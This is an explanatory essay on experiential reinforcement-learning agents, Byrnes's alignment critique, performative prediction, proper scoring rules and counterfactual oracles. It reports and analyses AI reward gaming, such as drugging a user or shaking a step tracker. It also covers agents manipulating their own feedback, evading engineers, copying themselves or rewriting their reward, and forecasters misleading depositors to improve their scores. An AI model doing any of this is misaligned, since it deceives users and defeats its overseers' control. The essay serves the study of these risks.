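Finally, the assistant would *plan and reason about experience* instead of only imitating human reasoning. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People got past those ideas by testing them against the world. An agent could do the same with a *world model*, which predicts the results of its actions. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next.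 Later observations would correct the model.

Parts of this exist, but the chapter describes no agent that has learned for months from a single real-world stream. The best results it reports come from games and formal mathematics, where the rules are fixed and the reward is clear.

### How user feedback would adjust the reward

A single measured signal is a poor goal for an assistant meant to do whatever its user wants. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this and sketch a two-level scheme.

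The user states a goal in words, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network then acts as the reward function, converting the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into a single number. For this goal, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. At the lower level, the agent learns by trial and error to maximise the number. At the upper level, the user sometimes reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback changes how the network selects and combines the signals. The agent then continues learning with the revised reward.

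To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the reward starts as a weighted sum of changes from the user's normal day, with 0.6 for every thousand extra steps, 0.2 for every extra hour of sleep, and 0.2 for an improvement in heart rate. The assistant tries recommending late-evening walks and morning walks, and neither has affected heart rate yet.

| Recommendation | Extra steps (thousands) | Extra sleep (hours) | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
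|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-evening walk | 2 | −1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Morning walk | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The late walk earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, so the assistant learns to recommend it. After two weeks the user reports being exhausted. The upper level lowers the weight on steps to 0.3, raises the weight on sleep to 0.6, and leaves 0.1 for heart rate. Late walks now earn 0.3 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0, and the assistant switches to morning walks. The user gives one piece of feedback, while the wearable supplies thousands of readings. This is why Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning.

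They do not specify how the upper level should learn. The user in the example might have been exhausted because of the walks, a cold or a new baby, and a single low rating does not show which. The upper level therefore has its own difficult learning problem, and far less data to learn from.

### Knowledge as prediction

The assistant needs to know how late walks affect sleep, and in Sutton's research programme, knowing something means being able to predict experience. For example, knowing that there is a chair across the room means being able to predict what you would see if you walked over to it and what you would feel if you sat down.

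A *general value function* is a precise form of such a prediction. It estimates the total of some signal from now on, provided that the agent behaves in a particular way. To define one, a designer or the agent itself chooses a policy π (a rule for selecting actions), a signal *C* to add up, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later amounts count for less. The value of a situation *s* is then the expected total

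v(s) = E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + … | start in s and follow π].

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the signal is the reward. The function is "general" because the signal can be anything the agent observes, such as steps, sleep or battery charge. The discount can also vary with the situation, so the sum can stop at a chosen event.

An agent could learn this value by waiting until all the signals had arrived, but in a stream that never ends it would wait for ever. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, avoids this by using the agent's next estimate in place of the rest of the future. If *V* is the current estimate and the agent moves from situation *s* to *s′* while observing a signal *C*, the update is

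V(s) ← V(s) + α[C + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The step size α controls how far each observation moves the estimate.

Suppose the health assistant is predicting the user's steps, in thousands, under a policy of suggesting a walk every morning. With γ = 0.9, a steady 5,000 steps a day would add up to 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, and the assistant's estimate on Monday is 50. The user then walks 8,000 steps, and on Tuesday the estimate for the new situation is 52. The error is

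8 + 0.9 × 52 − 50 = 4.8.

With α = 0.1, the estimate for Monday's situation rises by 0.48 to 50.48. On Wednesday the assistant can correct Tuesday's estimate in the same way. It never has to wait for a final result, and its predictions improve while it is still acting on them.

This prediction is correct for only one way of behaving. If the assistant stopped suggesting walks, the user might take fewer steps, and 50.48 would be wrong even if nothing else in the user's life had changed. The assistant can learn a separate value function for each policy it is considering. Course slides from McGill University (2026) describe an agent in which one stream of experience supports all the learning processes. Such an agent can learn about a policy it follows only some of the time by giving more weight to the stretches in which its actions matched that policy.

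The agent decides what to do by comparing these predictions. If the expected total is 50.48 with morning suggestions and 46 without them, an assistant rewarded for step count will keep making the suggestions. The incentive to influence what follows comes from choosing actions by their predicted reward, not from the update, which only moves an estimate closer to what followed.

### A bank-run forecast inside an agent

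The probability of a bank run by Friday can also be expressed as a general value function. The signal is 1 when a run begins and 0 otherwise, and the sum stops when a run begins or when the bank closes on Friday. Without discounting before then, the expected total equals the probability of a run. However, this probability assumes a particular policy, and if the agent publishes forecasts, that policy includes what it publishes.

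Suppose the agent estimates a 40 per cent chance of a run if it publishes a high figure and 10 per cent if it publishes a low one. If its reward is higher when the bank survives, it will publish the low figure, even if the high one is more accurate. As it observes withdrawals, it will correct both estimates and get better at choosing figures that keep depositors calm. This may be what the bank's managers want, but a depositor who reads the figure as an honest forecast has been misled.

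Experiential agents and the frozen predictor of Bengio and colleagues both have to make conditional predictions. Other people use the frozen predictor's published forecasts, and later events do not change its weights. An experiential agent uses its own forecast to guide an action, and the effects of that action correct its next forecast.

The loop has advantages. An agent that sees the result of every forecast can detect a change in how depositors react within days, while a predictor with fixed weights may repeat the same error until its operator replaces it or supplies better information.

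### The safety case for an agent that keeps learning

Silver and Sutton claim that experiential learning could make AI safer in some ways. A learning agent can adapt when the world changes, for example after a pandemic or a hardware failure, whereas a fixed system can become badly suited to the new conditions. The agent could also recognise that its behaviour was causing people concern or distress, and change it. The two-level scheme could gradually correct a mistaken reward. In the thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward before the AI had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton also expect the need for physical experience to slow any self-improvement, since an AI that designs a drug still has to wait for the trials.

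They concede that these agents also carry greater risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer opportunities to intervene, and one that moves away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

The first of these concessions weakens the argument for gradual correction, which depends on people noticing a problem in time to respond. The point about slow physical trials is sound for drugs but applies to only part of the programme. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs required no physical trials, and an agent can practise coding as fast as its computers run.

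Steven Byrnes doubts that a model with fixed weights can learn a deep new subject, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learners. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that every reward they suggest would lead a sufficiently capable agent to behave dangerously.

Many of Byrnes's examples are of specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. An assistant rewarded for the steps a tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it is rewarded for the user's sleep, it could drug the user. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could gather money and bribe whoever runs the exam. Byrnes argues that human feedback does not remove the problem, because the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving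 better ratings.

Byrnes thinks the upper level of the scheme fails for the same reason. As he understands it, the upper level chooses how much weight to give each of, say, 100 measured signals. If every combination produces a dangerous agent, a sophisticated method of choosing among them doesn't help. He finds the chapter vague and admits he may have misread it. A neural network could represent a more subtle reward than a weighted sum, but it would have to learn that reward from users' feedback, which the agent can influence.

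In the invented walking example, late walks earn 1.0 and morning walks earn 0.6 under the original reward. An assistant that could foresee a bad rating, and still judged the future by its original reward, would lose 0.4 a day if the user's complaint made it switch to morning walks. It could avoid the loss by asking for ratings only after the user had slept well. An assistant that counted whatever reward applied at the time would instead have an incentive to steer the user's feedback towards a reward that was easy to earn. Neither incentive matters much in a system too weak to plan this far ahead.

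Byrnes describes another problem, which would remain even if the reward were right. Agents of this kind usually judge a plan with a learned value function, because the actual reward arrives only after they have acted. Temporal-difference learning brings the value function close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new situations, which an inventive agent will keep finding. He compares such agents to people who avoid an addictive drug they would find rewarding, or who take medication to make alcohol unpleasant. These people act on what they value now and alter their future rewards to match. If an AI's plan is to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function, a correction afterwards comes too late.

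Developers usually deal with such faults by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Cursor's engineers did this when Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for quite a while, so he also expects Silver and Sutton's approach to produce impressive and profitable systems. He thinks the method would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat the engineers as an obstacle and hide what it was doing. Both sides therefore predict successes like Cursor's, so those successes cannot settle what would happen with much more capable agents.

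Byrnes doesn't think today's chatbots are much of a guide either. They get most of their behaviour, including ordinary kindness, from imitating human text, and an agent that learned mainly from rewards would not inherit that behaviour. Rewarding the agent only for short-term results might make it safer, but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, perhaps one resembling whatever makes people care about each other, but that nobody knows how to write it. His later essay *Foom & Doom 2* treats open-ended autonomous learning as a source of severe alignment problems in addition to the difficulty of writing rewards in code.

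Silver was more cautious in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said he did not want to claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research was still needed, but he suggested that feedback about human distress could make agents safer than current systems. Sutton, in a talk that Byrnes also quotes, asked whether the threat is a property of AIs or something people project onto them, since these AIs do not exist yet. Byrnes replies that the chapter reasons in detail about AIs that do not exist yet, and that Silver and Sutton could apply the same care to its rewards.

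Byrnes has the more convincing argument about the proposal as written, because the proposal depends on feedback that the agent can influence and does not explain how to protect that feedback. His stronger claim, that such agents would by default become ruthless and deceptive, depends on assumptions about much more capable systems that nobody has been able to test.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

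Both men have since founded companies to pursue the programme. Kahn (2026) reported in January that Silver was starting a company called Ineffable Intelligence, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* says he aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", meaning an AI that would surpass people in every meaningful way and work out the foundations of all knowledge for itself.

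By late April the company had raised 1.1 billion dollars at a valuation of 5.1 billion, without an established commercial product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). The British government's Sovereign AI fund has invested in it. In September the company gave six new recruits, some of them from DeepMind, the title of co-founder, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026), which describes its plan as building superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

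Sutton's work since the chapter has focused on how such an agent would learn. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Amii's summary of a talk he gave at an Alberta research institute, outlines an agent that plans with a model of the world and whose components all learn continually. In the walking example, a single step size, α = 0.1, controlled how fast the estimate changed. In OaK, every weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent keeps creating abstractions so that it can eventually plan in units larger than single actions.

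Sutton and Javed later left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. In BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he says that intelligence is "created and maintained from run-time experience", meaning that learning has to continue as long as the system is running. According to Sequoia Capital, Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts of power, roughly what a human brain uses.

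The two companies seem to differ about where the experience should come from. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of Silver's investors, describes a system with no pretraining and no imitation that learns "in a world built to teach it". Sutton and Javed distrust worlds that people build, and want agents to learn their own simulators from real experience. Sutton is also less strict about starting from nothing, since he expects people to copy a trained agent with its knowledge and let each copy keep learning.

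This difference matters for safety. An agent that learns only inside an artificial world is trained by its effects on that world, but once it learns from depositors or patients, its training depends on what it has done to them. Consequence-invariance, the condition behind the safety argument for frozen predictors, rules out this kind of training, whereas Silver and Sutton's whole aim is for agents to learn from the effects of their own actions.

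## How scoring on outcomes can reward a predictor for influencing them

An agent that learns from its own effects will learn to produce some effects and avoid others. A system that has no goal and only publishes probabilities can learn to do the same if someone compares its probabilities with what happened and uses the comparison to improve it.

A common way to mark a probability forecast is by squared error, also known as the Brier score. A run on the bank counts as 1 and no run as 0, and the error is the squared difference between that number and the forecast, so a forecast of 0.3 costs 0.49 if there is a run and 0.09 if there isn't. If the true chance of a run is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the average error is

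q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when *q* is a half. If the forecast has no effect on *q*, the forecaster cannot change the second term and does best by reporting *p* = *q*. Squared error is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. This guarantee depends on the forecast not affecting the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy listed this among his assumptions in 1956, but most later work takes it for granted.

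### The best-scoring forecast of a bank run

Suppose the chance of a run by Friday is 0.2 if nobody publishes a forecast, and 0.2 + 0.6*p* if the system publishes *p*. (The numbers are invented.) Putting this chance in place of *q* gives an expected squared error of

0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Error of the forecast | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
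| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

Only a forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after depositors have read it, but it gets the worst score. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are each wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the expected squared error, but they also make the outcome easier to predict, which subtracts 0.09. These two forecasts get the same score, although a forecast of 0 leaves the bank with a 20 per cent chance of a run and a forecast of 1 leaves it with an 80 per cent chance.

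The best forecasts depend on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, the usual measure in training language models, gives an unlimited penalty to a forecast of 0 if the event happens. The best forecasts under that rule are less extreme, at about 0.165 and 0.835, but both still score better than the honest forecast of 0.5.

It also depends on how strongly the forecast affects depositors. The next table uses squared error again, keeps the starting chance at 0.2, and varies how much a forecast of 1 would add to that chance.

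| Added chance of a run if the forecast is 1 | Self-consistent forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Chance of a run after the best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.211 | 0.194 | 0.210 |
| 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.125 | 0.238 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.2 or 0.8 |

When the effect is weak, the best-scoring forecast understates the risk by less than two percentage points, which would be hard to notice and might not matter. With the middle value, it understates the risk by about eleven percentage points.

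### Refitting and optimising

Whether a system ends up at one of these extremes depends on how it learns. Suppose the service covers many similar banks, and every quarter its operator resets the forecast to the latest frequency of runs. The first forecast is 0.2, the frequency before anyone published forecasts. When the service publishes this, 32 per cent of the banks have runs, so the operator raises the forecast to 0.32. The frequency then rises to 0.392, then to about 0.435, and continues towards 0.5, with the gap shrinking by 40 per cent each quarter.

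Runs become two and a half times as common even though nothing in this process follows a strategy. The operator only corrects honest errors, and the forecasts end up accurate. The score gets worse along the way, as the expected error rises from 0.232 towards 0.25.

Suppose a learner tries slightly different forecasts on similar banks and moves towards whichever gets the lower error. At 0.2 its expected error is 0.232, and at 0.1 it would be 0.218, so it lowers the forecast and eventually reaches 0. If the learner starts at 0.6, perhaps because it began during a panic, its forecast rises to 1 instead.

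The two methods can move in opposite directions from the same forecast, and calculus shows why. The slope of the expected error has two parts:

2(p − q) + 0.6(1 − 2p).

The first part is the effect of changing the forecast while the chance of a run stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing the chance of a run. When *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.32, the first part is −0.24, so refitting raises the forecast. The second part is +0.36. The total is therefore +0.12, and a learner that responds to both parts lowers the forecast. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes uses only the first part, because a recorded outcome is a fixed number in the calculation.

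Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave names to the two end points. Let θ be a model's parameters, ℓ the loss (the error on one case), and D(θ) the distribution of cases that results from releasing that model. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it brings about:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

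It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when every model is judged on the data that it would itself bring about:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Each refit multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, where ε measures how strongly the data respond, β the smoothness of the loss and γ its convexity. Convergence requires this factor to be below 1. For squared error β/γ is 1, and for the bank ε is 0.6, so the gap shrank by 40 per cent a round. Without these conditions, refitting may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome always goes against the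 forecast, and the refitted forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A central bank that rescued a bank exactly when the published risk was high could produce a similar alternation.

They also show that stable and optimal models cannot be very far apart when the data respond only weakly to the model. In the bank example, their bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5, so the bound holds but is not very reassuring.

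Much of the research that followed aims for the optimum. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop algorithms that directly minimise the loss, including the effects of the model's own predictions. A lender could reasonably want this, since it cares about its losses however they come about. But a depositor reads a forecast to learn the chance of a bank run, and the same algorithm would train the forecaster to mislead them.

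Checking the forecasts against outcomes won't reveal that refitting has done harm. After enough rounds, the service forecasts 0.5 and half the banks have runs, so its record looks perfect. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a much more general version of this point: a predictor can actively shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

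### Changing the score

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines how far a better scoring rule could remove this incentive. The paper assumes an expert, human or AI, who knows how each possible forecast would change the outcome and picks the forecast with the best expected score. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the expert believes after making it, as 0.5 does in the bank example.

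For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which another forecast scores better than the only honest one. If the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly at the very edge of the range. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random relations, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10, and in a quarter of the cases it was more than 0.138.

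An exponential scoring rule is a partial remedy for events with two outcomes. If the forecast's influence is limited, the rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. However, the penalty for a small mistake then varies enormously with the probability. It might be vastly larger near two-thirds than near a half, so a model trained this way could become less accurate at some probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this degree of accuracy has the same drawback, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

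A predictor may have bad incentives even if it is honest. In one version of the bank run example, a newspaper's AI makes the prediction, and publishing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would make that the actual probability of a run. Under squared error, 10 and 90 per cent get the same expected score, and both do better than 60. A predictor limited to honest forecasts would therefore have no reason to choose 10 per cent over 90, even though a run would be much less likely.

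Boeken and colleagues instead remove the unpredictability from the score. A single outcome doesn't show how unpredictable the event was, but with two or more outcomes under the same conditions, an operator can estimate the unpredictability and subtract it. Suppose the service publishes the same forecast for two similar banks. If the forecast is 0.5, the corrected error is −0.25 when only one bank has a run, and +0.25 when both or neither do. These average zero when the true chance is 0.5. A forecast of 0 now has an average error of 0.04, so the honest forecast of 0.5 scores better. This seems the neatest solution for a service with many comparable cases, but it doesn't work for a one-off event such as an election. It also doesn't protect the banks, which still have an even chance of a run under the honest forecast.

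Forecasters can also make their predictions conditional, for example by giving the chance of a run if the central bank lends money and the chance if it doesn't. If the forecast affects depositors only through the central bank's choice, each of these chances stays the same whatever the forecaster publishes, but the forecaster can still influence the choice. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one plan succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, its client chooses the first plan, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that the first plan has only a 0.2 chance, the client chooses the second, the expected error falls to about 0.19, and the lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries the first plan.

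A guardrail could have the same problem, because the actions it blocks have no outcomes to score. If its operator trained it to minimize its average error on the actions it let through, it could improve its score by overstating the harm of actions whose outcomes are hard to predict.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes giving each of two or more forecasters its own score minus the average of the others'. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the client towards a plan whose outcome is easy to predict, because the others' scores rise too. Hudson proves that the client chooses the best plan under suitable rules for choosing, and that a symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this only if it is zero-sum. The main result assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead adds audits to a model with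 two outcomes and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

Hudson also tested the idea with eight actions, eight outcomes and a small simulated world. The client did worse with models trained on an ordinary score than with zero-sum models. The ordinary models became very accurate about whichever action the client took, but their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The zero-sum models avoided this pattern, and zero-sum training also removed the behaviour from models that had already learned it. However, Hudson deliberately included the forecast's effect on the client in the training calculation. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a learner gets credit for its influence, but not how often ordinary training gives such credit.

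### Krueger's tests of hidden incentives

The best evidence on that question comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Krueger et al. call an incentive hidden if a learner doesn't respond to it, and they wanted to know which training methods lead learners to do so. They built two tasks so simple that a learner able to find the incentive would almost certainly act on it.

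In the first task, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should predict zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. A high prediction therefore increases the current error but reduces the next round's. Ordinary gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network a little after each error, did not teach the model to exploit this, so it passed the test.

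The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point immediately and gains it one point in the next round. Training counts only the current round's reward, so the agent is supposed to defect every time. Agents trained with simple reinforcement learning almost always defected.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel, compares them at intervals, and replaces the worst 20 per cent with duplicates of the best. Large populations often failed both tests, even though the measure of performance stayed the same. Failures were more common with populations of up to 1,000 and with short intervals between comparisons. A different outer method, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over several rounds, also produced cooperation in the second task.

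Population-based training failed even without a long interval. The researchers suggest that a copy that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it collects the delayed reward when the copies are compared. Selection then favours it without any calculation about the future. They found a related effect in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and here involved no selection among copies. The Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only after they gave it an artificial memory and set its first state by hand. Without that preparation, it always learned to defect.

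Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, the next learner there gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training in both tasks, and Q-learning passed every time. The exception was a population of ten with a comparison after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

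Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which 20 learners recommended news articles to ten types of user. Showing an article increased users' interest in that subject and changed which types of user came back. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the learners accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and faster, and changed the mix of users faster. Among learners of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60 per cent accuracy, and caused less below that level. Context swapping did not significantly affect the amount of change under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable there because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another.

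These results are strong evidence about selection. A company that keeps whichever of its frozen models has the best live record is running a slow version of population-based training. Selection can also act more easily on the bank forecast than on Krueger's tasks, because the benefit comes in the same round. Suppose one frozen forecaster always publishes 0.5 and another always publishes 0, each for its own group of 52 similar banks. The first always has a squared error of 0.25. The second has a lower average error if at most 12 of its banks have runs, which happens about three times in four. Context swapping would not prevent this, because each forecast affects its own score before anyone can move the forecaster elsewhere.

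### How far the argument applies to present systems

A predictor can learn to exploit its influence only if its forecasts affect the events, those effects are detectable in the data it learns from, and its training gives it credit for them. The slow rise from 0.2 towards 0.5 requires only that the forecasts affect the events.

Many forecasts affect the events they predict. Perdomo and colleagues mention traffic predictions that change drivers' routes, crime predictions that move police patrols, and default predictions that lead a bank to charge risky borrowers more, which makes them more likely to default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that the effect occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. This is too broad, because a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing. Lists of examples also don't show how large the effects are. The size matters because a weak effect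 in the second table moved the best-scoring forecast by less than two percentage points. The effect is much more certain in products that score a person's reaction to the output, such as Cursor's Tab, because the person whose behaviour the model predicts always sees the suggestion.

Detecting this kind of influence is difficult. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on the problem, writes the chance of an outcome as p*(*x*, *ŷ*), where *x* describes the case and *ŷ* is the prediction. To separate the effect of *ŷ* from that of *x*, a learner needs to see similar cases that received different predictions. A forecaster that always gives the same number to the same kind of bank never provides this comparison. The problem is worse for rare events, since even 52 banks were enough to identify the better-scoring forecaster only three times in four, and most published forecasts of bank runs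 would come with far fewer cases. Tab has an enormous number of cases to learn from. A capable language model might not need its own data at all, since it could have read that alarming forecasts cause bank runs and could apply this to itself.

Training methods differ most in whether they give a forecast credit for influencing the outcome. Training a network to match recorded outcomes gives no such credit, which is probably the main reason to expect ordinary predictors to behave well. Reinforcement learning can give it if the system publishes varied forecasts and is rewarded based on what follows, because forecasts that did well partly through their influence become more likely. This can happen even if training looks only one step ahead, since that step's reward already includes the effect. But if the same method uses questions that were settled before training began, a forecast made during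 training cannot change the answer. The counterfactual oracle design similarly separates forecasts from outcomes by scoring a predictor only when nobody saw its answer.

There is little direct evidence about language models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes the same loop in language models that keep updating themselves, where each update can change the data for the next, but it is mainly about drawing valid statistical conclusions from such data. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns, without presenting measurements, that continual learning makes these shifts worse and that an evaluation repeated often enough can become part of what a model learns from. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies a related problem, in which models are trained on user feedback rather than forecasting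 accuracy. Composer's broken tool calls are another related case, from live use, but Composer made no forecasts.

This would not be difficult to test in simulation. Researchers could have a language model publish forecasts to simulated depositors who behave according to 0.2 + 0.6*p*, then train one copy to match the recorded outcomes and another by reinforcement learning on its score. If the argument is right, the first copy's forecasts should settle near 0.5 and the second's should move towards an extreme. The same behaviour would be much harder to detect outside a simulation, because real depositors also respond to news, rumours and each other.

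Hudson lists two other ways a model could come to exploit its influence, even if training never rewarded it for doing so. It might have learned to search for the forecast with the best expected score, and might include its own influence when calculating that score. Or it might have learned to pursue a good score while training on historical data, which it could not influence, and continue to do so after release, when it can influence outcomes. Neither has the kind of experimental support that Krueger's work gives to selection. Both are still a concern for a frozen predictor, because they could occur in a model that never learned from its own published forecasts.

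## Predictor designs that forbid learning from their own effects

A predictor cannot improve its score by influencing events if the score never depends on an answer that anyone has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) based a design on this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They define an oracle as an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it from control.

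Whenever someone puts a question to their counterfactual oracle, a random device decides what happens to the answer. Usually the operator switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally the device withholds the answer, so that nobody ever reads it. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the oracle's accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

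where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity the oracle had to predict, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I* equals 1 if the device withholds the answer and 0 if people read it. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward whenever it has readers. It does best by reporting the value it expects *F* to have if nobody sees the report. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the design as a diagram of causes, in which the actual world, where people read the answer, has no effect on the reward.

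### What a counterfactual oracle costs

The counterfactual oracle's answers are accurate only if nobody reads them. In the bank example, it would publish 0.2, the chance of a run without a forecast, but once depositors had read that forecast, the chance would rise to 0.32.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error in a small experiment. They trained a network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecasts. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from withheld forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. The only forecast for the company in this example that would come true after publication is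 10.5, and nothing in the training moves the network towards it.

A bank regulator may still prefer the oracle's figure, because it shows how much danger the bank is in before anyone comments on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which prompt people to prevent the predicted harm. But a depositor deciding whether to join the queue needs to know the chance of a run now that everyone has read the forecast.

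Withholding answers also makes training slow unless many questions go unanswered. Armstrong and O'Rourke say only that the probability of withholding an answer should be small. If it is 1 per cent, an operator who wants 10,000 outcomes to train on needs 1,000,000 questions, which would take about 27 years at 100 questions a day. Withholding 10 per cent would cut this to under three years, but one question in ten would go unanswered. The operator could not exempt urgent questions, because an oracle scored only in quiet weeks would learn nothing about crises. Training on old records first would help, though not with anything that has changed since.

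*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that withholds answers only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so real users always get an answer. But the oracle then has to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, and there are no real cases of a withheld answer to check that prediction against.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after withholding an oracle's answer, the operator must not put the same question to a second oracle, because people would read the second answer and the outcome would no longer show what happens without a forecast. Much the same problem arises if several companies publish forecasts about the same bank and only one forecast is withheld.

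The oracle in this design keeps learning while in service, from every answer that the device withholds, so it needs neither fixed weights nor a fixed dataset. But the effects of its published answers must stay out of training, and this is harder than it looks over a long period. A forecast published on Monday can change the conditions for one withheld on Wednesday. If an operator ran several oracles for a year, each with its own banks, and kept the one with the best score on withheld questions, an oracle that had made its banks more predictable would have an advantage. The population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested rewarded influence in this way. Stored memory would make the problem worse if it helped an oracle plan across questions.

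### Asking a pretrained model what it would expect to see

When a model is trained only on old text, none of its forecasts are published during training, so training cannot reward it for their effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes conditioning such models. The user supplies evidence about the world, usually in the prompt, and the model predicts what else one would observe if that evidence were real. To get help with research, the user might describe a capable team starting a project and ask for the paper the team published a year later.

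The choice of evidence in the prompt can greatly change a model's output. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote the introduction to a report that supposedly contained one. It may only have been predicting the claims such a report would contain.

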